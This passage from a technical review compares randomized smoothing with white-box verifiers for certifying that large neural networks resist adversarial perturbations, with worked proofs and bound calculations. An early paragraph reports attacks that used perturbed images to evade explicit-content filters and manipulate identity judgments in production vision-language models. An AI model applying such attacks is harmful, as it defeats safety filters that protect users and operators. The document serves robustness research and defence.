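# Certifying the robustness of very large neural networks: randomized smoothing compared with white-box verifiers

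## What is a robustness certificate, and what must each approach know about the model?

A neural network that classifies images takes an image's pixel values, computes a score for each class, and answers with the highest-scoring class. A robustness certificate is a proof that this answer stays the same for every input change inside a stated set, for example every change that moves no pixel value by more than a given amount. Researchers mostly obtain such proofs in one of two ways. With randomized smoothing, they run many noisy copies of the input through the network and count the votes for each class, without looking inside the network. With a white-box verifier, they use the network's weights to compute guaranteed limits on its outputs. The choice affects how large a network they can certify, how much computation the proof takes, and whether the proof covers the network itself or the classifier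 defined by the noisy votes.

### Why surviving an attack proves little

Certificates exist because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Researchers first observed them in neural networks in 2013, according to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. People cannot tell the two pictures apart. GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

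Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation is mostly arithmetic. A unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If each of n inputs shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. Each input moves by only ε, but the change in the sum grows with n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so at ε = 0.007 the sum moves by about a thousand times the size of a typical weight. For a whole network, the attacker takes the direction from the gradient, which is computed with a single backward pass, as in training.

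Neural networks remain vulnerable to adversarial examples after more than a decade of work on the problem. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images using only publicly available image encoders, then sent them to production models whose weights they had not seen, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In tests of identity manipulation and of evading filters for explicit content, the attacks succeeded in 22% to 100% of cases across six models. The team deliberately used an old attack, so these rates are a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve.

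One natural defence is to train the network on attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues did this for handwritten digits, and the error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe what followed: attackers replaced their one-step method with multi-step ones, defenders responded with a new training scheme, and attackers then targeted that scheme too. A network that resists one attack may still fail against another. Checking every altered image is not feasible either. If each of the 150,528 values can stay the same or move one step up or down, the number of candidates has more than seventy thousand digits.

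### What a certificate states

A certificate needs a set of changes to range over, and that set is its threat model. For images it is usually a ball around the original input x₀, which Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, define as

$$B_{p,\epsilon}(x_0)=\{x:\|x-x_0\|_p<\epsilon\}.$$

With p = 2 this is the ℓ2 ball, all inputs within Euclidean distance ε. With p = ∞ it is the ℓ∞ ball, all inputs in which no coordinate changes by more than ε. For text, the set might contain every version of the input with up to k words replaced. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) instead uses a small ball around the list of numbers that represents each word.

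The choice of ball determines which changes a certificate covers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by all 255 brightness levels, ten pixels by 80, or a thousand by 8. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values, each can move by only about two thirds of a level. A panda-style change of one level everywhere is invisible, but its Euclidean length is about 1.5, so it falls outside the ball.

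Inside the ball, the quantity to pin down is the smallest lead that the current class y₀ keeps over a rival class y′:

$$\mathcal{M}(y_0,y')=\min_{x\in B_{p,\epsilon}(x_0)} f(x)_{y_0}-f(x)_{y'}.$$

If the model's answer scores higher than every rival throughout the ball, no input in the ball changes the answer. The certified radius of an input is the radius of the largest ball around it for which the certificate holds. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the method certifies to at least that radius. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, one of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers was right on 67% of test images and had a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

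Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, which researchers can identify because they have the labels. A certificate alone does not guarantee that an answer is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same class with the same confidence for every image. Each of its answers gets a certificate, but most of the answers are wrong.

A sound method never certifies a false claim. A complete verifier is a sound one that, given enough time, either proves the claim or finds a counterexample, whereas an incomplete verifier may answer "unknown". Attacks give an upper bound on the number of robust images, and sound verifiers give a lower bound. If an attack flips the answer on 40 of 100 images and a sound verifier certifies 35, then between 35 and 60 images are robust, and 25 are undecided. A complete verifier could settle those 25 given enough time, but Li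 and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete, and the complete methods in their survey have worst-case running times that grow exponentially with network size. VNN-COMP, the field's annual contest, penalizes wrong verdicts but not "unknown" answers. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 for a wrong verdict (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

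### Votes or bounds

Randomized smoothing starts from any classifier f, the base classifier, and builds a new one from it. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often when random Gaussian noise of strength σ lands on the input:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr[f(x+\varepsilon)=c],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to compute a cautious lower estimate of its share of the vote, which a theorem converts into a certified radius. If that estimate is not above one half, the procedure abstains. The user fixes a failure probability α in advance, the chance that sampling error makes the certificate invalid; Cohen and colleagues used 0.001. The procedure needs only black-box access, the ability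 to send inputs and read outputs. However, the base classifier has to recognize noisy images, and a network trained without noise may not. Denoised smoothing addresses this by placing a separate noise-removing model in front of the unmodified classifier.

A verifier needs white-box access, which means access to all the weights and every operation the network performs. It uses bound propagation, which starts with the range the threat model allows for each input value and computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds layer by layer. For example, if a and b both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, a unit that computes 2a − b must output a value between 0.2 and 0.8, whatever the attacker picks. If the bounds at the last layer guarantee that the leading class outscores every other class, the proof is complete.

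Bounds loosen as they pass through the network. Suppose a later unit computes a − a. The true result is 0, but plain intervals allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2 because the two terms are bounded separately. Better verifiers carry each bound as a linear function of the inputs, so that such terms cancel. They also replace each nonlinear operation with a relaxation, which is a simpler region, usually with straight or flat edges, that is guaranteed to contain every output of the operation. If the result is still too loose, branch and bound splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one until the property is proved for all of them or fails in one. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won VNN-COMP 2025, combines these steps on a graphics processor.

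White-box access also allows a shortcut based on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. The constant limits how fast the class scores can change, so a class with a large lead keeps it under any sufficiently small change to the input. The resulting bound tends to be very loose on ordinary networks, so people who use this method design networks to keep the constant small. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales this approach to models with a billion parameters.

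| | Randomized smoothing | White-box verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Black-box: inputs in, answers out | White-box: all weights and operations |
| Dependence on architecture | None in the proof, but the base classifier must cope with noise | Heavy: each kind of operation needs its own sound bounds |
| Result | Probabilistic, invalid with probability at most α | Deterministic |
| Model certified | The smoothed classifier | The original network |
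| Where the cost falls | Many queries at each use, and far more for each certificate | Computation and memory at proof time; ordinary use takes one pass |

A smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier, so an operator who wants its protection has to deploy the smoothed one and take a vote over many noisy copies of each input. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, a prediction without a certificate used 100 noisy copies and took 0.15 seconds, while a certificate took 110 seconds. A white-box verifier certifies the deployed network without changing it, but its proof usually covers only one input and its neighbourhood, so each new input needs another proof.

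Cullen and colleagues point out that smoothing spreads easily over many processors and needs only enough memory to hold the model, whereas bound propagation may need only a single pass, but that pass takes a lot of time and GPU memory. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds that most verifiers depend heavily on the details of each architecture. *LipNeXt* makes the main objection to smoothing, which is that even an error rate below 0.1% rules it out where security is critical, and that lowering α takes significantly more samples. The first point is a judgement about the application, but the second looks overstated, at least in the easiest case, where every noisy copy gets the same label. In that case, the formula of Cohen and colleagues implies that going from one failure in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius.

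### The parts of a modern network

Most of a verifier's work is analyzing the inside of the network, which smoothing can ignore. The networks of interest are now largely transformers. A transformer turns its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or patches of an image), represents each token as a row of numbers, and passes the rows through a stack of similar blocks. In the version Liu and colleagues describe, each block applies attention and then a small feed-forward network. After each of these two steps, it adds the step's input to its output and normalizes the result.

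**Attention** lets each token draw on the others. The block multiplies the rows by three weight matrices to get queries Q, keys K and values V, and computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where d_k is a fixed scaling number. Each entry of QKᵀ scores how relevant one token is to another. An ordinary layer multiplies an input by a fixed weight, which is easy to bound. In QKᵀ both factors depend on the input, so both move when an attacker changes it, and the graph of their product is a saddle-shaped surface.

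**Softmax** turns a row of scores into positive shares that add up to one, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising any one score lowers all the other shares, so a verifier that bounds each output separately loses information. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) identifies softmax attention as the reason transformers remain harder to verify than other networks.

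**Normalization layers** subtract the mean of a token's numbers, divide by their standard deviation, and then rescale, so the divisor depends on the input. The layer's position also matters. The method in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes the query-key product exactly for BERT-tiny, a very small text model that normalizes after attention, but has to add an error term for GPT-2, which normalizes before it.

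**Activations** are the nonlinear steps inside the feed-forward part. The classic one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Branch and bound can treat its two straight pieces as separate cases and be exact in both. GELU, common in transformers, is a smooth curve, so its pieces are still curved after splitting. Gated activations multiply the outputs of two branches, which again creates the problem of a product whose factors both vary.

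**Mixture-of-experts routing** replaces one feed-forward part with many, called experts. A small router sends each token to a few of them. A slight change in the input can switch a token to a different expert, which may change the output abruptly. A verifier must account for every expert the router could choose for any input in the ball.

### How large is large?

Researchers usually measure a network's size by its number of parameters, the weights and other values set in training. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used denoised smoothing to certify BEiT large, an image classifier with 305 million parameters. The model that removed the noise was larger, at 552 million. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in text, attaches an image encoder to a language model, so its parameter count is the sum of the two.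 Mistral Large 4, a language model with 1 trillion parameters, is among the largest with publicly released weights. Mistral released it in October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. It has more than 3,000 times as many parameters as the BEiT classifier.

All of these are foundation models (large models that developers pretrain on broad data and reuse for many tasks) or their direct descendants. "Foundation-model scale" therefore runs from a few hundred million parameters to a trillion, and a method that works for the smallest of these models may be useless for the largest. The largest graphics card available to tools at VNN-COMP 2025 had 24 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Mistral Large 4 would fill more than forty such cards, and a verifier would need additional memory for its bounds.

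## How can smoothing certify a network that it can only query?

Randomized smoothing uses only the model's predictions on noisy copies of an input, so it does not need to compute bounds through the network. A theorem converts the share of copies that get the same prediction into a certified radius, and its proof does not depend on how the network works.

### From a share of votes to a radius

Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier f returns class c_A when Gaussian noise of strength σ lands on the input x. Cohen and colleagues proved that if p_A is above one half, the smoothed classifier g returns c_A for every input closer to x than

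$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and its inverse Φ⁻¹ gives the z for a given probability. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. With σ = 0.5, the radius is therefore about 0.5 if the network assigns 84% of the noisy copies to the class, and about 1.0 if it assigns 97.7%.

When an attacker adds a change δ to x, the noisy copies come from a Gaussian centred on x + δ, and g keeps its answer if f still returns c_A on more than half of them. But the operator has measured f only around x, so the certificate must hold for every classifier that returns c_A on a share p_A of the noisy copies of x.

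Imagine an adversary who may design f freely, as long as f answers c_A on a region holding a share p_A of the noise around x. The adversary wants that region to hold as little as possible of the noise around x + δ. The best points to include are those that the shift makes much less likely. For any point z, the ratio of its density after the shift to its density before is

$$\frac{\mu_{x+\delta}(z)}{\mu_x(z)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^{\top}(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

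which depends on z only through δᵀ(z − x), a measure of how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. The adversary should therefore fill the region from the back, starting with the points furthest away from where the attack is heading, and stop when it holds a share p_A. This gives a half-space: everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Trading any part of it for an equally probable part beyond the boundary would only help the defender, because every point beyond the boundary has a higher ratio. Cohen and colleagues adapt this step from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result of 1933 about the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart.

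The rest is one-dimensional. Along the direction of δ, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, so the boundary sits a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of x. The attack moves the centre ‖δ‖ closer to it. The worst possible f now returns c_A with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.977, the boundary is 1.0 ahead. An attack of length 0.6 leaves c_A with at least 79% of the vote, and an attack of length 1.0 can bring it down to a tie.

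With more than two classes, c_A only has to beat its strongest rival. If that rival has probability p_B, the radius becomes

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The adversary now chooses an f that answers c_A in a half-space behind x and the rival class in another half-space ahead of it. Moving x forward lowers the probability of c_A and raises the rival's, and R is the distance at which the two are equal. This general form gives a larger radius than the two-class formula when the votes c_A loses are spread over several classes. At σ = 0.5, for example, shares of 0.6 for c_A and 0.1 for the rival give a radius of 0.38 instead of 0.13. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds that the general form can certify a class with less than half the vote, but that its confidence intervals take extra care because the estimated probabilities depend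 on one another. Cohen and colleagues set p_B to 1 − p_A in their experiments, having seen that the votes c_A lost usually went almost entirely to one rival, in which case the simplification barely reduces the radius.

The vote shares alone cannot prove a radius larger than R, because the half-space classifier has exactly those shares and its smoothed version changes its answer just past R. For a particular network, though, the formula can greatly underestimate the true radius. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional f that answers "no" on an interval around zero and "yes" everywhere else, with the interval just narrow enough to hold slightly under half of the noise. The smoothed classifier then answers "yes" at every input, so no attack of any size can change its answer. At zero, however, "yes" gets only slightly more than half of the votes, so the certified radius can be arbitrarily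 small. A verifier that could look inside f might detect this robustness, but the formula uses only the vote shares.

### The earlier route through privacy

Cohen and colleagues gave smoothing its tight radius, but they did not invent the method. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, had already used noise to certify Google's Inception network on ImageNet. Differential privacy is a way of randomizing a computation on a database so that changing one record barely changes the distribution of the results. They treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. If the noise provides privacy at strength ε with a small slack τ, then for every class k and every allowed change δ, the expected score s_k satisfies

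$$\mathbb{E}[s_k(x)]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[s_k(x+\delta)]+\tau.$$

An allowed perturbation can lower the top class's expected score, or raise any other class's, only by a limited amount. The predicted class therefore cannot change if the top class's expected score at x exceeds (1 + e^ε)τ plus e^{2ε} times the highest expected score of any other class.

The argument is sound but loose. For vote shares of 0.99 and 0.01, the formula that Cohen and colleagues derive from it gives a radius of 0.55σ, while their own formula gives 2.33σ, about four times as much for the same queries. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) places a proof based on Rényi divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the two. It also describes a later derivation of the tight radius from a Lipschitz property. Whatever f is, Φ⁻¹(p_A),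 as a function of the input, changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so an attacker must travel at least σΦ⁻¹(p_A) to bring it down to zero. With smoothing, the operator sets this constant by choosing σ, whereas a designer of Lipschitz networks has to control this kind of constant through the weights.

### Why the architecture drops out

The adversary in the proof can pick any function, including the real network, so the radius holds whether the network contains attention, GELU or anything else. It holds even when a mixture-of-experts model abruptly switches a token from one expert to another. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the "black-box" property, meaning that for a given threat model, the certificate depends only on the class probability. The theorem also allows f to be random, so it covers models that sample their answers and may reply differently to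 the same input.

The operator can choose which processing steps count as part of f, as long as the noise is added before all of them. For example, a remote service may accept only 8-bit images, which forces the operator to clip the noisy pixel values to the allowed range and round them. The noise is no longer Gaussian after clipping, but the theorem still applies because clipping, rounding and the network together form a single function of the unclipped copy, whose noise is Gaussian. Any resizing or cropping on the server is also part of f, even if the operator does not know about it. Carlini and colleagues counted their denoiser as part of f. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* also includes a second language model, which sorts the first model's replies into "harmful" and "harmless", so that each free-text reply counts as a vote for one of two classes.

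Noise added later in the pipeline changes the certificate. Image classifiers usually standardize their input by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, about 0.225 for ImageNet. If the operator adds noise after this step, a radius of 1.0 guarantees only about 0.22 in the original pixel units. Cohen and colleagues avoided this by making standardization the first layer of f. Lecuyer and colleagues allowed noise at a deeper layer, but then someone has to bound how much the earlier layers can amplify a change, which requires white-box access.

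The operator has to assume that every query reaches the same f and that the answers are independent. If the provider replaces the model halfway through the count, or if earlier queries influence later answers, the statistics below no longer apply, and the operator may not be able to tell from outside. An update to the model also voids the certificates issued for the old version.

### From votes to a certificate

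The operator can only estimate p_A. Cohen and colleagues' procedure uses a first sample of 100 copies to guess the class, then counts how many copies in a larger, fresh sample the network assigns to that class. If the count is k out of n, the operator uses k and n to compute a lower bound on p_A that is too high with probability at most α. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹ of that bound.

The lower bound comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, published in 1934. It is the value of p at which the probability of getting k or more votes out of n is α. Suppose 990 of 1,000 copies agree and α is 0.001. The observed share is 0.99, but the lower bound is about 0.976, so at σ = 0.5 the operator can claim a radius of 0.99 instead of the 1.16 that the observed share would give.

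The fresh copies matter because the winning class's share of a count probably overstates its true share a little. Suppose two classes are exactly tied. If the operator picks the winner and estimates its share from the same votes, a large enough chance imbalance toward either class produces a false certificate, and the failure probability approaches 2α. With fresh copies, only an imbalance toward the class already chosen can do so. If the first 100 copies point to the wrong class, the later count will almost always show its share below one half, and the operator abstains. The certification procedure in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* uses a single sample for both steps. With two classes, computing the bound at α/2 would fix this while barely reducing the radius.

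A certificate guarantees g's prediction, but g depends on exact probabilities, so the operator can only estimate that prediction. For ordinary predictions, Cohen and colleagues count the votes on a small number of noisy copies and abstain if the leader's margin over the runner-up could be due to chance. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, they abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions at 100 copies were on images that g misclassified anyway.

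An attacker can exploit the gap between g and its estimate. No change within the certified radius flips g's answer, but a change close to the edge may push the vote almost to a tie, and the deployed system will then abstain most of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a margin as well. By the worst-case formula above, keeping c_A at 60% of the vote or more throughout the ball reduces the certified radius by σΦ⁻¹(0.6), which is 0.13 at σ = 0.5.

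### Why more queries buy so little radius

The best outcome for the operator is that all n copies get the same answer. In that case the Clopper–Pearson bound has a simple form. If the true share is p, a unanimous vote has probability pⁿ, and setting this equal to α gives a bound of α^{1/n}. No vote can do better, so σΦ⁻¹(α^{1/n}) is a ceiling on the radius whatever the model. For σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001 it comes to:

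| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p_A | Largest obtainable radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Raising the number of queries from 100 to 100,000 increases the largest radius that smoothing can certify by a factor of about two and a half. After n unanimous votes, the operator still cannot rule out that a share of roughly 6.9/n of the noise gets a different answer (6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1/α). The proof must assume the worst case, in which this share lies in the tail of the Gaussian beyond a flat boundary, and the certified radius is the distance to that boundary. Ten times as many queries shrink the share tenfold, but a Gaussian tail thins out so quickly that the boundary moves outward only a little. The radius therefore grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm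 of n. A radius of 4σ takes about 220,000 unanimous votes, 5σ takes 24 million, and 6σ takes 7 billion.

This ceiling affects the results of Cohen and colleagues. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, their certified accuracy was 29% at a radius of 1.5 and zero at 2.0. Even a perfect vote could not have certified a radius above 1.91, so the drop to zero does not mean that the model suddenly became fragile. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* reports a similar effect on LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, at the same σ and α. The average radius with 100 copies was about half the average with 10,000, close to the ratio of 0.47 between the corresponding ceilings in the table.

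On inputs where the model's answers vary, extra queries soon stop helping for another reason. If 90% of the copies agree, the radius at σ = 0.5 is about 0.38 with 100 copies, 0.56 with 1,000 and 0.63 with 100,000. The exact probability would give 0.64, so queries after the first few thousand add little. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) therefore chooses the number of copies for each input separately, since cutting it equally for all inputs reduces the radius by an unpredictable amount. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) replaces Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are slightly too cautious, with a randomized version that removes the excess caution. Clopper–Pearson intervals also assume that the operator fixes n beforehand. If the operator instead keeps checking the bound and stops once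 it looks good enough, the chance of a false certificate can exceed α. Confidence sequences stay valid however often the operator checks, so they allow early stopping. None of these methods raises the ceiling on the radius by much, because the ceiling comes from the thin tail of the Gaussian.

### What the operator needs instead of the weights

The remaining way to certify a larger radius is to add more noise, since the ceiling grows in proportion to σ. More noise also lowers the agreement needed for a given radius. To certify a radius of 1.0, the model must give the same answer on 97.7% of noisy copies at σ = 0.5, but only on 84.1% at σ = 1.0. However, the model makes more mistakes on noisier copies. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues was right on 57% of images at σ = 0.5 and on 44% at σ = 1.0. At a radius of 2.0, it certified 19% of images with σ = 1.0 and could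 certify none with σ = 0.5, but at a radius of 0.5, it certified only 38% with σ = 1.0, compared with 46% with σ = 0.5.

Instead of white-box access, smoothing requires a base model that recognizes the input under heavy noise. The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and σ = 0.5, a typical noisy copy lies at a Euclidean distance of about 194 from the original, a hundred times the largest radius in the table. An ordinary training set contains no images this noisy.

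Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by training the base classifier on noisy images. They found that matching the training noise to σ worked best, and that too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) object that such training raises costs, can reduce accuracy on clean images, and undermines the idea that smoothing can be added to a finished model. An operator who can only query a model remotely cannot retrain it at all, and so needs a denoiser unless the model already copes with noise. The operator can check this by sending noisy copies of images whose labels are known.

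## What must a white-box verifier work out for attention, normalization and smooth activations?

A white-box verifier needs a sound bound for every operation in the network, whereas smoothing needs a model that stays accurate under noise. A single loose bound can prevent certification. For a plain ReLU network, the bounds take only a few lines of arithmetic.

### Bound propagation on two neurons

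Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which an attacker can set anywhere between −1 and 1. Two hidden neurons receive z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the leading class beats its rival by the margin

$$m = 3.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2).$$

The verifier has to prove that m is positive for every allowed input.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic. Both z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU output lies between 0 and 2, and m is at least 3.5 − 2 − 2 = −0.5, which is too low to certify robustness. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic lets z₁ and z₂ reach 2 together, which would require x₁ = 2, a value outside the allowed range.

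CROWN, the 2018 method behind α,β-CROWN, replaces each ReLU with two straight lines instead. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from a negative l to a positive u, then

$$\alpha z\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}\qquad\text{for any }\alpha\text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve. In the example it is (z + 2)/2, and substituting it for both neurons gives

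$$m\ \ge\ 3.5-\frac{z_1+2}{2}-\frac{z_2+2}{2}\ =\ 1.5-x_1\ \ge\ 0.5.$$

The two x₂ terms cancel, and the resulting lower bound proves the margin positive, though it is below the true minimum of 1.5. The last step, minimizing a linear function over the threat model, is always easy. Over a ball of radius ε around x₀, the minimum of λᵀx + δ is λᵀx₀ + δ − ε‖λ‖, where ‖λ‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients for an ℓ∞ ball and their Euclidean length for an ℓ2 ball.

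For a neuron that raises the margin, the verifier uses the lower line, so the slope α matters. To bound ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) from below, it can set α = 0 and get 0, which is exact, or set α = 1 and get z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which can be as low as −2. CROWN uses a fixed rule: slope 0 if the negative part of the interval is longer than the positive part, and slope 1 otherwise. Here the two parts are equally long, so CROWN picks slope 1 and gets the worse bound. α-CROWN treats every slope as a free parameter and improves it by gradient steps. These steps can stop at any point because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound.

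If the constant in the margin were 2.5 instead of 3.5, the true minimum would be 0.5, but the linear bound would be −0.5. Branch and bound would still prove the margin positive by splitting on the signs of z₁ and z₂. In each of the four cases both ReLUs are exactly linear, and the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁, 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, 2.5 − x₁ + x₂ or 2.5. All four are at least 0.5. With n undecided neurons, however, there can be 2ⁿ cases.

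A deeper network needs an interval for every hidden neuron before the verifier can draw any lines, so CROWN substitutes backward from each of these neurons to the input. In a transformer this becomes expensive, because attention makes each token depend on all the others and the verifier has to keep coefficients for every pair of tokens. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, built what they believe was the first verifier for transformers and worked around this cost. Inside attention layers, their method moves forward and writes each bound as a linear function of the few words that the attacker can change. Everywhere else, it substitutes backward. They compared the options on small classifiers of Yelp reviews, with one word moving in an ℓ2 ball:

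| Direction of propagation | Average certified radius | Time per example |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 0.947 | 140 seconds |
| Forward only | 0.599 | 12 seconds |
| Forward in attention, backward elsewhere | 0.946 | 26 seconds |

Interval arithmetic also degraded badly with depth in their larger models. With one, two and three layers, it certified average radii of about 3 × 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 0.48, 0.15 and 0.07 for the linear bounds.

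### Queries times keys

Inside an attention layer, the first operation without a ready-made bound is the score. For one query and one key it is

$$s=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{h=1}^{d_k} q_h k_h,$$

and the attacker can move both factors of every product. Suppose the verifier has already established that q lies between l_q and u_q and that k lies between l_k and u_k. Shi and colleagues enclose the product between two planes:

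$$l_k\,q+l_q\,k-l_q l_k\ \le\ qk\ \le\ u_k\,q+l_q\,k-l_q u_k.$$

The product minus the lower plane is (q − l_q)(k − l_k), and the upper plane minus the product is (q − l_q)(u_k − k). Neither difference can be negative inside the box, so both planes are sound.

These expressions also give the size of the error. If both intervals have half-width r, each plane is off by exactly r² at the centre of the box. An attention score adds up d_k such products and divides by √d_k, so its bound is off by √d_k·r². In GPT-2 small, where d_k is 64, this is 8r². A half-width of 0.1 gives an error of 0.08, but a half-width of 0.5 gives an error of 2, and raising a score by 2 multiplies its exponential in the softmax by about 7.4. Attention bounds therefore tend to be tight for small perturbations and to loosen quickly as the perturbations grow.

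Away from the centre, the error of a single plane can reach 4r². The lower plane of Shi and colleagues touches the surface along the edges where q or k is smallest, and is furthest off at the corner where both are largest. A dual plane has the opposite behaviour:

$$qk\ \ge\ u_k\,q+u_q\,k-u_q u_k.$$

The second plane's error is (u_q − q)(u_k − k), which is zero at the corner where the first plane is worst. Taking whichever plane is higher at each point would cut the largest error from 4r² to r². However, the result is a bent surface, and carrying both planes through every later operation would make the number of planes grow exponentially.

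BuFFeT, the method of Liu and colleagues, gets around this by writing the bent surface with a ReLU. If L₁ and L₂ are the two lower planes, then

$$\max(L_1,L_2)=L_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(L_2-L_1)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,L_1+\alpha\,L_2.$$

The inequality is the lower line for a ReLU from the two-neuron example. The result is again a single plane, and it is sound for every α between 0 and 1. When α = 0, it is the plane of Shi and colleagues. The same method works for the upper bound.

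Both planes are off by r² at the centre, so every mixture of them is too, and BuFFeT cannot reduce the √d_k·r² error there. It does change the tilt of the plane, which affects how much cancels later. Suppose q and k both equal an input x that lies between −1 and 1. Their product is x², which is never negative. L₁ becomes −2x − 1 and L₂ becomes 2x − 1, and each can be as low as −3. An even mixture is the constant −1, so mixing cuts the error in the lower bound from 3 to 1, which is r².

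Liu and colleagues offer two ways to choose α. The first borrows the fixed rule for ReLU slopes and compares the positive and negative parts of the range of L₂ − L₁. If the verifier computes that range from the intervals for q and k, as their formulas do, it always runs from −w to w, where w is the product of the two interval widths. The two parts are then equal and the rule cannot favor L₁ or L₂, a problem their paper does not discuss. A verifier could break the tie with tighter bounds on L₂ − L₁, for example by writing it as a function of the original input. The second way is to optimize every α by gradient steps on the final margin. This works better in their tests but takes 34 to 97 times as long as using the planes of Shi and colleagues.

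For this step, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* writes queries and keys as polynomials in shared variables that range from −1 to 1, instead of using planes. This way, x times x stays x², which has a minimum of 0. Multiplying a polynomial with h₁ terms by one with h₂ terms gives h₁h₂ terms, which grows too large over many layers, so the method keeps the largest terms and converts the others into independent intervals. Keeping none of them would reduce the method to interval arithmetic. In the paper's experiments, keeping 16 was enough for nearly exact results.

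Attention also multiplies the softmax weights by the values, a second product in which both factors vary with the input. The same planes bound this product, with errors that depend on how wide the bounds on the softmax weights are.

### Softmax

Shi and colleagues break softmax into steps that they can already bound. They enclose each exponential between two lines, add up the exponentials, take the reciprocal of the sum, and bound the final multiplication the way they bound a query-key product. Each step is sound, but the resulting bounds allow softmax outputs that don't add up to one.

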